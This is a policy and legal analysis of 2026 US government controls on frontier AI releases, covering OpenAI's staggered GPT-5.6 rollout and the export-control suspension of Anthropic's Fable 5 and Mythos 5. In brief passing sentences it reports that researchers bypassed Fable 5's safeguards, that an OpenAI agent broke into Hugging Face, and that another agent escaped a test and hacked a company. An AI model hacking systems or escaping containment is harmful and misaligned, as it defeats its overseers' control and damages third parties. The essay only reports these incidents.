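Outsiders know the framework's contents from people who attended the meetings. They told Axios that it applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. A covered model must also have "state-of-the-art" abilities and present a national security risk, but the text defines neither phrase clearly. During the review, high-security systems would hold the model, few employees could use it, and logs would record who did. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review, so developers would have no single office to deal with. Companies also heard that they should submit models as close to launch as possible.

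It makes sense for testers to ask for the finished model before release, because a half-trained one reveals little about the version the public will use. This also makes review more expensive for the developer. A company can keep working on an unfinished model while outsiders test it, but once the model is ready, each day of review delays sales.

Even the companies inside the process were working largely from memory of the final text, sources told Axios in September. Officials had sent them a draft and received their edits, but would not let anyone scan or photograph the final version at the August meeting. The sources still did not know how to tell whether a model was covered, and one summed up the definition as "you know what I mean". They also did not know whom to contact in the government or who would have access to the models.

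The secrecy drew objections from groups that seldom agree. On 9 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 27 other organisations, including the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might have to withhold some passages. They argued mainly that early access to the models gives officials "the power to deny or restrict access for the general public". The order does not grant that power, but by September the signatories had seen officials limit a release without it.

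They also argued that a framework known only to the largest companies would disadvantage smaller laboratories. Fortune (2026) had reported the same fear in August, that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". The worry is reasonable, but there is no evidence yet that buyers treat the review as a seal of approval.

By early December there was still no public sign that the White House had published the framework.

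### Who asked OpenAI for what

OpenAI had taken a position on release decisions before any of this affected its own product. On 2 June, the day Trump signed the order, it published a blueprint for federal rules, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. OpenAI wanted a permanent and stronger CAISI. According to a summary on longform.social, it did not want CAISI to become a gatekeeper, and it argued that a shortage of government staff should never delay a release.

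A source told Axios that the White House's cybersecurity and science offices had asked for the limit on GPT-5.6 because of the model's "Mythos-like" ability, a reference to the Anthropic model that had alarmed security officials in April. The source also said that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models.

Altman spoke with Lutnick on Wednesday 24 June. No transcript is public, and accounts of the conversation differ in tone. Axios reported that Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, relaying The Information, describes what is apparently the same call as a warning not to proceed without the agreement of more agencies.

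Altman told staff about the limited release the same day and sent them a memo on Thursday. The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model Over Security Concerns* (2026) draws on the memo and on people who knew of the staff meeting. OpenAI's own account, published on Friday 26 June, agrees with the article on most points but differs on who controlled the customer list.

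| Point | OpenAI's public post | Altman to staff, according to The Information |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the limit | The US government requested it | The federal government asked for it |
| Choice of customers | OpenAI "shared" the partners' participation with the government | The government was "approving access customer by customer" |
| Wider release | In the coming weeks | Perhaps a "couple of weeks later", if all went well |
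| Reason for agreeing | The strongest path to broader availability | The best path to a wide release as soon as possible |

Officials can veto customers only if OpenAI needs their approval, rather than just informing them. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had said the government must clear customers first. OpenAI did not say this in its public post. Altman's memo to staff is probably more reliable, because he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the government's role to employees, while publicly calling officials gatekeepers would have embarrassed people OpenAI still needed. But nobody has publicly named a customer that the government turned down, so it is unknown whether officials ever used a veto.

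In the post, OpenAI objected that this kind of process keeps the best tools from users, developers, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It did not claim that the government had exceeded its powers, and it tied its consent to work on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

General release followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. In between, CAISI tested the models while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. Altman said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with officials including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S*). He did not say what they were. If the changes fixed weaknesses in the safeguards, the delay improved safety somewhat, but if they concerned customers or terms of sale, the review had gone beyond its purpose. Quartz (2026) reports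 that reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them, which sounds more like work on safeguards.

Quartz also reported that OpenAI and the administration were still discussing a possible government shareholding. No public evidence connects those talks to the review, but they mean the company was negotiating with the administration over much more than one model during the same weeks.

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, went through the review more calmly. Altman said the process was not mandatory, adding "But we of course did it", according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*. OpenAI had already voluntarily slowed the release to add safety testing, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On 3 September it opened Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. Astra is better at hacking than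 GPT-5.6, but this time there were no reports of officials approving customers one by one.

### The law on informal coercion

US courts have long dealt with officials who get their way through requests rather than orders. In Bantam Books v. Sullivan (1963), the Supreme Court considered a Rhode Island commission that was meant to protect young people from harmful reading. The commission couldn't ban books, but it sent a wholesale distributor lists of those it found objectionable, thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer would then visit to ask what he had done about the lists. The distributor stopped selling the books and returned his unsold copies.

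The Court held that this was censorship even though the distributor had technically been free to refuse, because people do not lightly ignore a veiled threat of prosecution. It also did not matter that he never sued, since the publishers whose books he had sent back brought the case.

In the Vullo case the justices applied the same principle to pressure on insurers. The National Rifle Association alleged that the regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices found four questions helpful in telling a threat from an attempt to persuade: how the official worded and delivered the message, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the official referred to bad consequences. No single answer decides the matter, and judges must look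 at all the facts together.

Murthy v. Missouri, decided a month after Vullo, made such claims harder to bring. Two states and five social media users wanted a court order to stop federal officials from pressing platforms to remove posts. The Court ruled 6–3 that they lacked standing, the personal stake needed to sue. The platforms had moderated similar posts before officials contacted them and had their own reasons to continue, so the plaintiffs could not show that particular officials had harmed them or were likely to do so again.

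A developer in OpenAI's position would first have to show that releasing a model is speech, which the booksellers did not have to do. A federal appeals court held in Junger v. Daley (2000) that the source code of encryption software is protected, but OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 as a service that runs on its own computers and does not publish the model's code or parameters. It might argue that a model's answers express its designers' choices, but no precedent settles the point.

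The evidence on whether there was a threat is mixed. The White House offices that made the request do not license anything OpenAI sells, and everyone describes their message as a request. Lutnick, however, had just used his department's export powers against OpenAI's closest rival. A court could well find that his call carried an implicit threat, especially if The Information's version is the accurate one. But no report has him mentioning a consequence, and OpenAI has never said publicly that it felt threatened. Internal emails would be important evidence, and only a lawsuit is likely to bring them out.

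The company would also have to show that officials were targeting its speech. Vullo allegedly disliked the gun group's views. The government would answer that it cared about what GPT-5.6 could do to a computer network, not any opinion the model might express. That answer is fairly convincing on the public record. A company that officials had openly attacked for its views could make a much better case.

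A developer would find causation easier to prove than the social media users did, because the officials spoke to the company directly and their request delayed its own product. But the government could point out that Anthropic staged the release of Mythos Preview in April without any order, and that OpenAI's post also gives the model's new abilities as a reason for a phased release. A judge might conclude that OpenAI would have held the model back for a while anyway.

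A court could order officials to stop the pressure only if future harm were likely, and the limits on GPT-5.6 ended after 13 days. Damages from federal officers are almost impossible to get, because in Egbert v. Boule (2022) the Supreme Court refused to let people sue them for retaliating against their speech. In 2025 an appeals court rejected even the claim against Vullo, a state official, holding that the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

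A developer could argue that officials acted without legal authority instead of making a free-speech claim. But the main statute for challenging agency actions covers final decisions, and judges might not treat a phone call or a request from presidential advisers as one.

The practical reasons not to sue are stronger than the legal ones. Courts took about six months to rule on the Pentagon's action against Anthropic, while OpenAI had its release within two weeks of the preview. A judge can issue a temporary order in days, but few would do so when security officials object that a model can break into networks. A lawsuit would also antagonise a department that decides export licences and a government that buys the company's products. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the framework depends on companies that want to be in the government's "good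 graces". Such companies will seldom go to court, so the absence of lawsuits is poor evidence that none of them feel coerced.

### The case for calling it licensing, and the replies

The argument that the United States now licenses frontier models in practice rests on the sequence of events, so it does not depend on winning a coercion case. Officials asked for a limit, a cabinet member wanted more agencies to agree, the company waited, and the public got the model after the government had finished its tests. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) had raised a similar possibility in June, when it asked whether officials might use early access to impose "soft mandates" or win concessions from developers.

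On this view, an informal licence can be worse for a company than a legal one. Applicants for a legal licence usually get written criteria, a deadline, reasons for a refusal and a way to appeal. In Freedman v. Maryland (1965), the Supreme Court made some of these protections compulsory for film censors, who had to decide quickly and go to court themselves to block a film. A developer whose release depends on a phone call has none of these protections. The White House can also truthfully say that it never refused permission, so nobody can be held responsible for a delay.

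Defenders of the process first reply that the danger is real, and OpenAI's own tests support them. On ExploitBench, the browser-attack benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text, according to OpenAI. It also found flaws in Chromium and Firefox, though it did not build a complete working attack on its own. The danger grew with Astra, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. By September an OpenAI agent had also broken into Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models.

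This is a good argument for testing before release and for giving testers enough time, but a weaker one for government approval of each customer. If the safeguards were sound, most ordinary businesses could have used the model safely. Otherwise, the remedy was to fix the safeguards, and a list of approved firms would help only until they were fixed.

The framework also leaves out open models, including the Chinese ones that attackers can download. The review still has some use because the best closed models are clearly better at hacking than the open ones, but the extra time it gives defenders lasts only until the open models catch up.

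A second reply is that the delay was short, which is true of GPT-5.6. Thirteen days is a reasonable wait for a careful review of a dangerous product, and car makers and drug companies wait far longer. But the order allows longer delays. GPT-5.6 and Astra reached their first general or limited release 56 days apart, on 9 July and 3 September. A full 30-day review would take up more than half of such a gap, and the partners' exclusive period would follow. Developers can offset some of the delay by testing during the review, though less if they may submit only finished models. Delays would also be harder on a small company with one product, which has less income while it waits.

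Defenders also point out that OpenAI agreed. Altman later praised the process, "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next review to go more smoothly. There is no reason to doubt his sincerity. A company that sells a powerful hacking tool benefits from being able to say the government has checked it, and would share the blame if something went wrong after an unchecked release.

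OpenAI said it agreed because doing so would bring wide availability sooner. That implies the company expected a refusal to cause delay, which is how an applicant for a licence reasons. It might have expected nothing worse than public alarm or more questions from officials, or it might have expected a letter like the one Anthropic received. Its public statements fit either explanation.

On balance, the GPT-5.6 preview amounted to de facto licensing, mainly because the government apparently approved individual customers and because the commerce secretary had just shown what he could do to a company that released first. Astra is a less clear case. OpenAI was willing to be reviewed, had its own reasons to go slowly and seems to have kept control over which customers got access. If later reviews follow that pattern, they will look more like an industry custom than a licence.

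The best evidence that the scheme is voluntary would be a developer that declined a review and released its model anyway without adverse consequences. No leading developer is known to have tried this. The White House could make declining easier by publishing the framework and stating in it what happens to a company that declines.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September the administration took a different approach when Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page statement that Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, wrote more bluntly that under its terms the companies were to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

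Unlike the framework, the accord is public. Each company pledged four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and that keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
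- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that any problems are fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The accord covers a wider range of dangers than section 3 of the order, which covers only hacking. It also applies while a model is in training and after its release, whereas the order's review comes just before launch. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened during tests inside the companies, a stage that a 30-day review would miss.

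The accord has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described it as voluntary, and it carries no penalty for ignoring it. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A company that publicly promised an audit and never held one might face a claim for misleading customers under consumer-protection law, but nobody has tested such a claim on a pledge like this one.

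The participants disagreed about the significance of the accord they had signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters that it was only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. Sacks's claim was premature in September, because no company had yet done anything under the accord.

The administration has since tried to make it more concrete. At the 3 December meeting, the companies committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 and will "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same date, according to Reuters. The White House announced the dates, so a missed deadline would at least be visible.

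The accord gives officials no say over when a company releases a model or who may buy it, so they have much less leverage than they did under the GPT-5.6 arrangement. It also gives the public little protection if a company handles a problem badly. The auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to notify the government, the public or the owner of a system that a model has broken into.

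## Export controls applied to an AI model

The June framework relied on developers to volunteer, but export-control law is compulsory. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick applied it by letter to two Anthropic models that were already on sale. The law was written mainly to stop goods and designs from reaching foreign powers. Within hours, nobody outside the government could use either model, including Americans, whom the law does not cover.

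### How the licence system works

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department decide which American goods, software and technology need a licence before they go abroad. Its Bureau of Industry and Security does this through the Export Administration Regulations. Most controls apply to listed items, such as advanced chips. The bureau gives each one a classification number, which together with the destination determines whether the exporter needs a licence. Other controls depend on who will use the item, so an unlisted product may still need a licence if a foreign military intelligence service is likely to get it.

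Technical knowledge can also reach another country through a person who never leaves the United States. The regulations treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Lawyers call this a deemed export. American citizens and lawful permanent residents are exempt. A company that shows controlled designs to an engineer on a temporary visa may need a licence even if the designs stay in the building.

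The bureau usually creates a new control by publishing a rule. An is-informed letter is quicker because it takes effect at once and the bureau does not have to publish it. The bureau had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) adds that they often come before broader public restrictions.

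A company that receives a letter it thinks unlawful has few good options. Wilful violations of the act carry fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, so few executives would ignore the letter and argue about it later. Export-control decisions are also exempt from the Administrative Procedure Act, so the company cannot make the usual argument that the agency acted arbitrarily. It can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or acted wholly outside the statute, but the second argument rarely succeeds. In Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases where an agency has gone entirely beyond its powers and violated a specific prohibition.

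Until June 2026, the US government had applied export controls to AI almost entirely through chips. The exception was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which put the weights, or trained parameters, of the most advanced closed models on the control list. The government never enforced the rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying it "stifled American innovation".

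The formal rescission came only in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). A control on weights therefore still existed on paper in June, but it would have been of little use to Lutnick because Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and get answers back without ever receiving the weights.

### The order of 12 June

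Officials were already worried about who could use Anthropic's strongest models. In April the company had given Mythos Preview to 12 large American firms through Project Glasswing, a programme that helps organisations find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers find them. It later added about 40 more. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the government then approved a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when asked. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before the next model came out.

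On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the planned release several times and that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

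Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On 11 June Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, discussed the problem with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan's sources said that Jassy had mentioned it during a call about something else. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions, who said that Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. If so, officials had asked for faults in one company's product and were not simply responding to an alarm. At least five other companies also called officials on Thursday evening or Friday morning, according to Axios.

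The two sides also describe Friday differently. Anthropic's side says the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. Officials say they spent hours urging the company to act, and one told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (also reported by IAPP). The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because more than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with officials that day and argued that they had misunderstood the weakness. Bessent told him he was making a bad decision, according to Fortune (2026). By either account, Anthropic had less than a day to persuade the government.

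Lutnick's letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m., required Anthropic to get an individual licence to provide Mythos or Fable "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text published by Bloomberg and quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3*. The order covered in-country transfers and deemed exports, so it also applied to Anthropic's foreign staff. The company could apply through the bureau's ordinary online portal, and the requirement would last until the bureau revised or withdrew it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

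Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer that evening. The order did not expressly require this, but Lutnick seems to have wanted it. The Wall Street Journal reported that when Amodei told him the company could not keep the model available under the order, Lutnick replied, "That's the point."

If that report is right, Lutnick used a power over exports to recall a product from the American market. An order aimed at foreign intelligence services would ordinarily try to spare American customers. This one led to a recall because Anthropic had no narrower way to comply at short notice. It also shut out people who could have helped. Rozenshtein pointed out that a control on foreign staff could bar some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable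 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Britain's AISI lost access while it was evaluating the models.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It called the reported bypass narrow and said that the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known. It also said that government testers, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat the safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. The company argued that requiring a recall for every narrow bypass would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

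Anthropic has an interest in playing the problem down, but an outside expert who read the Amazon report agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, head of the security firm Luta Security, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions. Most of them had not seen the report, so their letter is better evidence about how the restrictions harm defenders than about the weakness itself.

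The government's argument was stronger than the demonstration suggested. If a safeguard fails once on a harmless task, it might also fail on a dangerous one, and Fable 5 had Mythos-level abilities behind its filters. Weaker models could find the same flaws, but that does not answer the concern. A fair test would have checked whether the same method got Fable 5 to do anything that weaker models could not. Anthropic later said that the method had exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and the government has published no evidence to the contrary.

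Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to a different fear, that an organisation in China had used Mythos. According to thezvi, The Verge traced that report to an incident from weeks earlier. Officials may well have worried about both weak safeguards and improper access. But Anthropic needed to know which problem it had to solve, because a company can fix a weak safeguard by changing its filters and improper access by checking its customers.

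### From partial release to withdrawal

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks stalled two days later, after officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say no developer knows how to build them.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 requirement. According to thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, more than 100 American institutions listed in an appendix to Lutnick's letter regained access, including companies and government agencies. Fable 5, the version with the stronger safeguards, stayed offline. Restoring Mythos 5 before Fable 5 makes sense if the aim is to equip trusted defenders first, because Fable 5 would go to everyone else. But the exemptions also show that Lutnick could have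 issued a narrower order on 12 June, exempting Anthropic's staff and the partners he trusted while the dispute over Fable 5 continued.

He withdrew both controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and customers began to regain access the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocked Amazon's method in more than 99 per cent of cases. The company acknowledged that the filter would also block harmless requests more often during routine programming. An older model, Opus 4.8, would answer those requests instead.

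### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June, which Reuters saw, withdrew the controls and listed Anthropic's commitments. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reported that the bureau had also updated its evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users. The table compares the commitments with the two hazards the government had named, weak safeguards and foreign military intelligence.

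| Commitment in Lutnick's letter | Connection with the stated hazards |
|---|---|
| Detect and address security risks in the models proactively | Direct, since it covers weak safeguards |
| Inform the government of any malicious activity | Direct if it means hostile users, though the published wording does not define "malicious" |
| Work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for Mythos and Fable | Reasonable while the safeguards are in doubt |
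| Do the same for "future models" | Weak, because it covers models that nobody has tested |

The last commitment matters most for the boundary between oversight and leverage. The order concerned two products and a particular weakness, but to end it Anthropic accepted a continuing role for officials in products it had not yet built. The wording does not limit that role to models with dangerous hacking abilities or specify whether working "diligently" with the government on a release includes waiting for its approval. Baran reported that Commerce reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic failed to meet its obligations or circumstances changed. That makes the commitments easier to enforce than any in the White House Accord, although no statute defines them.

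The published commitments don't require Anthropic to check its users' nationality or do more to keep out Chinese or Russian intelligence services, even though the risk of such users was one of the order's legal grounds. Axios reported that Anthropic already blocked users in adversary countries. Either the government found those measures adequate, which would make the worldwide ban excessive from the start, or it mainly wanted something else.

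Anthropic went further in its own post than Lutnick's letter did. It promised the government expanded early access to models that "materially advance" abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered staff to work with government evaluators, advance copies of its threat reports and a significant amount of computing power for government testing and research. The early access would help officials find weaknesses before release rather than three days after it. The free computing power has less to do with the bypass, but it would help a testing office with a small budget.

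Anthropic described these commitments as a mix of existing work and new proposals, so not all of them were concessions made under government pressure. The company had worked with government testers for nearly two years and had long supported mandatory rules, but it wrote the list while its best products were off the market. It might have offered much the same without the order, but nobody can now tell which parts it would have refused.

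### Who shaped the decision

Lutnick signed the letter, but several other officials shaped it. Bessent received Amazon's warning and, with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, took part in the Friday meeting, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, joined some of the calls with Amodei. Transformer later described a struggle for influence in which Lutnick seems to have had less sway than Bessent, Wiles and the presidential adviser David Sacks. It reported that Bessent and Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

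Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the letter restored Lutnick's standing in the White House, which had been poor. Cairncross thought that the Treasury had become too involved. This suggests that the outcome depended partly on which official had the president's confidence that week, though it doesn't show that anyone acted in bad faith.

CAISI was the part of the Commerce Department best qualified to judge the safeguards, but its director at the time, Chris Fall, held his technical meetings after the order had taken effect. Officials relied on the NSA for their technical check. A White House official told Politico that they had run Amazon's findings past the agency and felt they had "proof". Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, wrote that CAISI had been under a stop-work order for most of the episode. That probably overstates it, because Transformer's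 sources said CAISI's testing had continued.

Kessler gave Congress a different account in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the House Foreign Affairs Committee, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said CAISI was responsible for that. He also confirmed there had been no interagency review. An ordinary licence application goes to the State, Defense and Energy departments, but an is-informed letter does not have to.

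Kessler's answer, which named CAISI as the source of the assessment, is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought well of the safeguards that the government had treated as a national emergency. CAISI may have formed that view only after 12 June, or it may have judged the safeguards strong overall and still worried about this bypass. It could settle the question by publishing its assessment with the sensitive parts removed.

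### Whether export law covers access to a model

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The law firm Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the second, given the models' reported hacking ability, but no precedent for applying it to every foreign person.

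The harder question is whether a customer who asks a model a question has received an export. The bureau said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely on someone else's computers is not an export, provided that no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau a power over remote access that the bill's supporters evidently thought it lacked.

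Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reaches the same conclusion by comparing a model with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, the instructions that programmers write, but excludes object code, the version that a computer runs, even though skilled people can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the source. The government's best reply would be that a rival can distill a model by asking it a huge number of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese companies do this. But if the chance of reverse engineering does not make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why the chance of distillation should make every answer from a model a deemed export.

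The government has a better argument, which Lutnick did not make. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers could meet that definition if they helped somebody use controlled hacking tools. An order on that basis could cover dangerous answers to foreign users without restricting the rest of the service. To justify a ban on all foreign access, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not separate dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

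Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter became public, therefore called the legal framework "facially plausible" and much stronger than the Pentagon's earlier action against Anthropic. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". Part of his concern was free speech, and rulings on 1990s encryption controls, such as Junger v. Daley, support that argument.

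Tech Policy Press observed that the export rules look broad enough at first glance to cover AI but don't settle whether the government has that authority. On the published text, the critics have the better argument about ordinary customers. The government's position is stronger for Anthropic staff who handle the weights, since access to weights probably releases technology.

No court ruled on the order. Anthropic complied and negotiated, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June after losing access. Legion, a California company with software developers in Canada, argued that the order went beyond what the export act allows and that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some sanctions. The government withdrew the order a week later, which gave Legion most of what it had asked for. Legion could still argue that the threat of new controls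 meant the dispute was not over, but judges are often reluctant to rule on an order that has ended.

On 18 June two Republican and two Democratic members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the procedure, which appear in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the act requires for emerging technologies, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. The question about lifting the order was particularly good, because a company cannot correct a fault without knowing what would count as a correction.

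### Was the order justified?

The government had to decide quickly. On 12 June the voluntary framework did not yet exist, and no statute gave an agency the power to stop a dangerous release. Officials had a warning from a company that knew the model well, an intelligence agency that took the warning seriously, and a developer that would not pause. If the warning was correct, each day of delay gave criminals and foreign spies a chance to use the model against hospitals or banks, and nobody could undo the damage. A mistaken pause would waste money and time, but the government could reverse it. The government ended the pause in less than three weeks, after Anthropic had strengthened the filter.

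Anthropic also made the government's case easier to make. The government could not be expected to accept a developer's own judgement that its product was safe, and even thezvi, who thought the alleged weakness trivial, wrote that the company should have taken Fable 5 down while it argued. A pause of a few days would have been much less damaging than 18 days offline, and it would have let Anthropic show the evidence to CAISI's engineers instead of debating it with cabinet members by phone.

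These arguments justify an emergency pause better than they justify the rest of the order. An emergency explains why officials acted before holding a hearing, but not why they gave the company no written reasons over the following days. It also doesn't explain why the order included Mythos 5. Amazon's report concerned a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, which is why only selected partners had it. If officials were worried about those partners, they could have removed the ones they distrusted, as they had reportedly done with the telecommunications company.

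The quick reversal shows only that the government did not intend to ban the models for good. The order ended when Lutnick was satisfied, without a published standard or an independent decision-maker, and Anthropic was losing customers every day until then. Such losses give a company a strong reason to agree to things it would otherwise contest. The commitment on future models may be harmless in practice, but the government obtained it through pressure that had little to do with those models.

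It is less clear whether the government singled Anthropic out. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not meet the bar that Mythos had set, which is a legitimate reason to treat them differently. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did publicly celebrate the order as proof that he had been right to shut the company out, but his department did not issue it, so his reaction is poor evidence of Lutnick's reasons. The safety concern was probably genuine, but mistrust of Anthropic also seems to have made officials less willing to accept its explanations.

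The Cato Institute (2026) criticised the decision for lacking a reasoned and transparent process and called on Congress to act. Anthropic also wanted legislation, saying that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In July Ted Lieu, a Democrat who had signed the letter to Lutnick, and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026). An OpenAI agent had just escaped a test and hacked a technology company. A shutdown power written by Congress would at least let developers know beforehand who could use it and when.

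### Later use of the power

The Commerce Department is not known to have sent another developer a letter like the one it sent Anthropic, and it has not needed to. In July, eight days after OpenAI's general release of GPT-5.6, a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June executive order, which describes that path as voluntary. His remark is the clearest official statement that developers who decline the review may face export controls.

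Anthropic has continued to release models, launching Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (MacRumors, 2026). There is no public sign that officials delayed them, so the commitment on future models has not obviously given officials a veto. It is not publicly known whether the government reviewed the models first or what it asked for.

The bureau next dealt with remote access through an ordinary rule. On 15 November it released new controls on advanced chips for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. It gave the public 60 days to comment, but the rule took effect before the comments were in. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule requires a licence to ship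 the chips, which are plainly exports. It does not treat the use of a distant computer as an export, whereas Lutnick's letter had treated the use of a model as one.

The same rule removed the Biden-era control on model weights from the list, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes. The United States therefore has no published export control written for AI models, but the bureau still claims the power to impose one on a single company by letter. A published control with a technical threshold would have let every developer know whether its models were covered. Mayer Brown suggested in June that the bureau could publish one using an existing holding category for newly controlled items. The bureau has not done so, and developers still have to guess which model abilities would lead it to send a letter.

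## Government purchasing power and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

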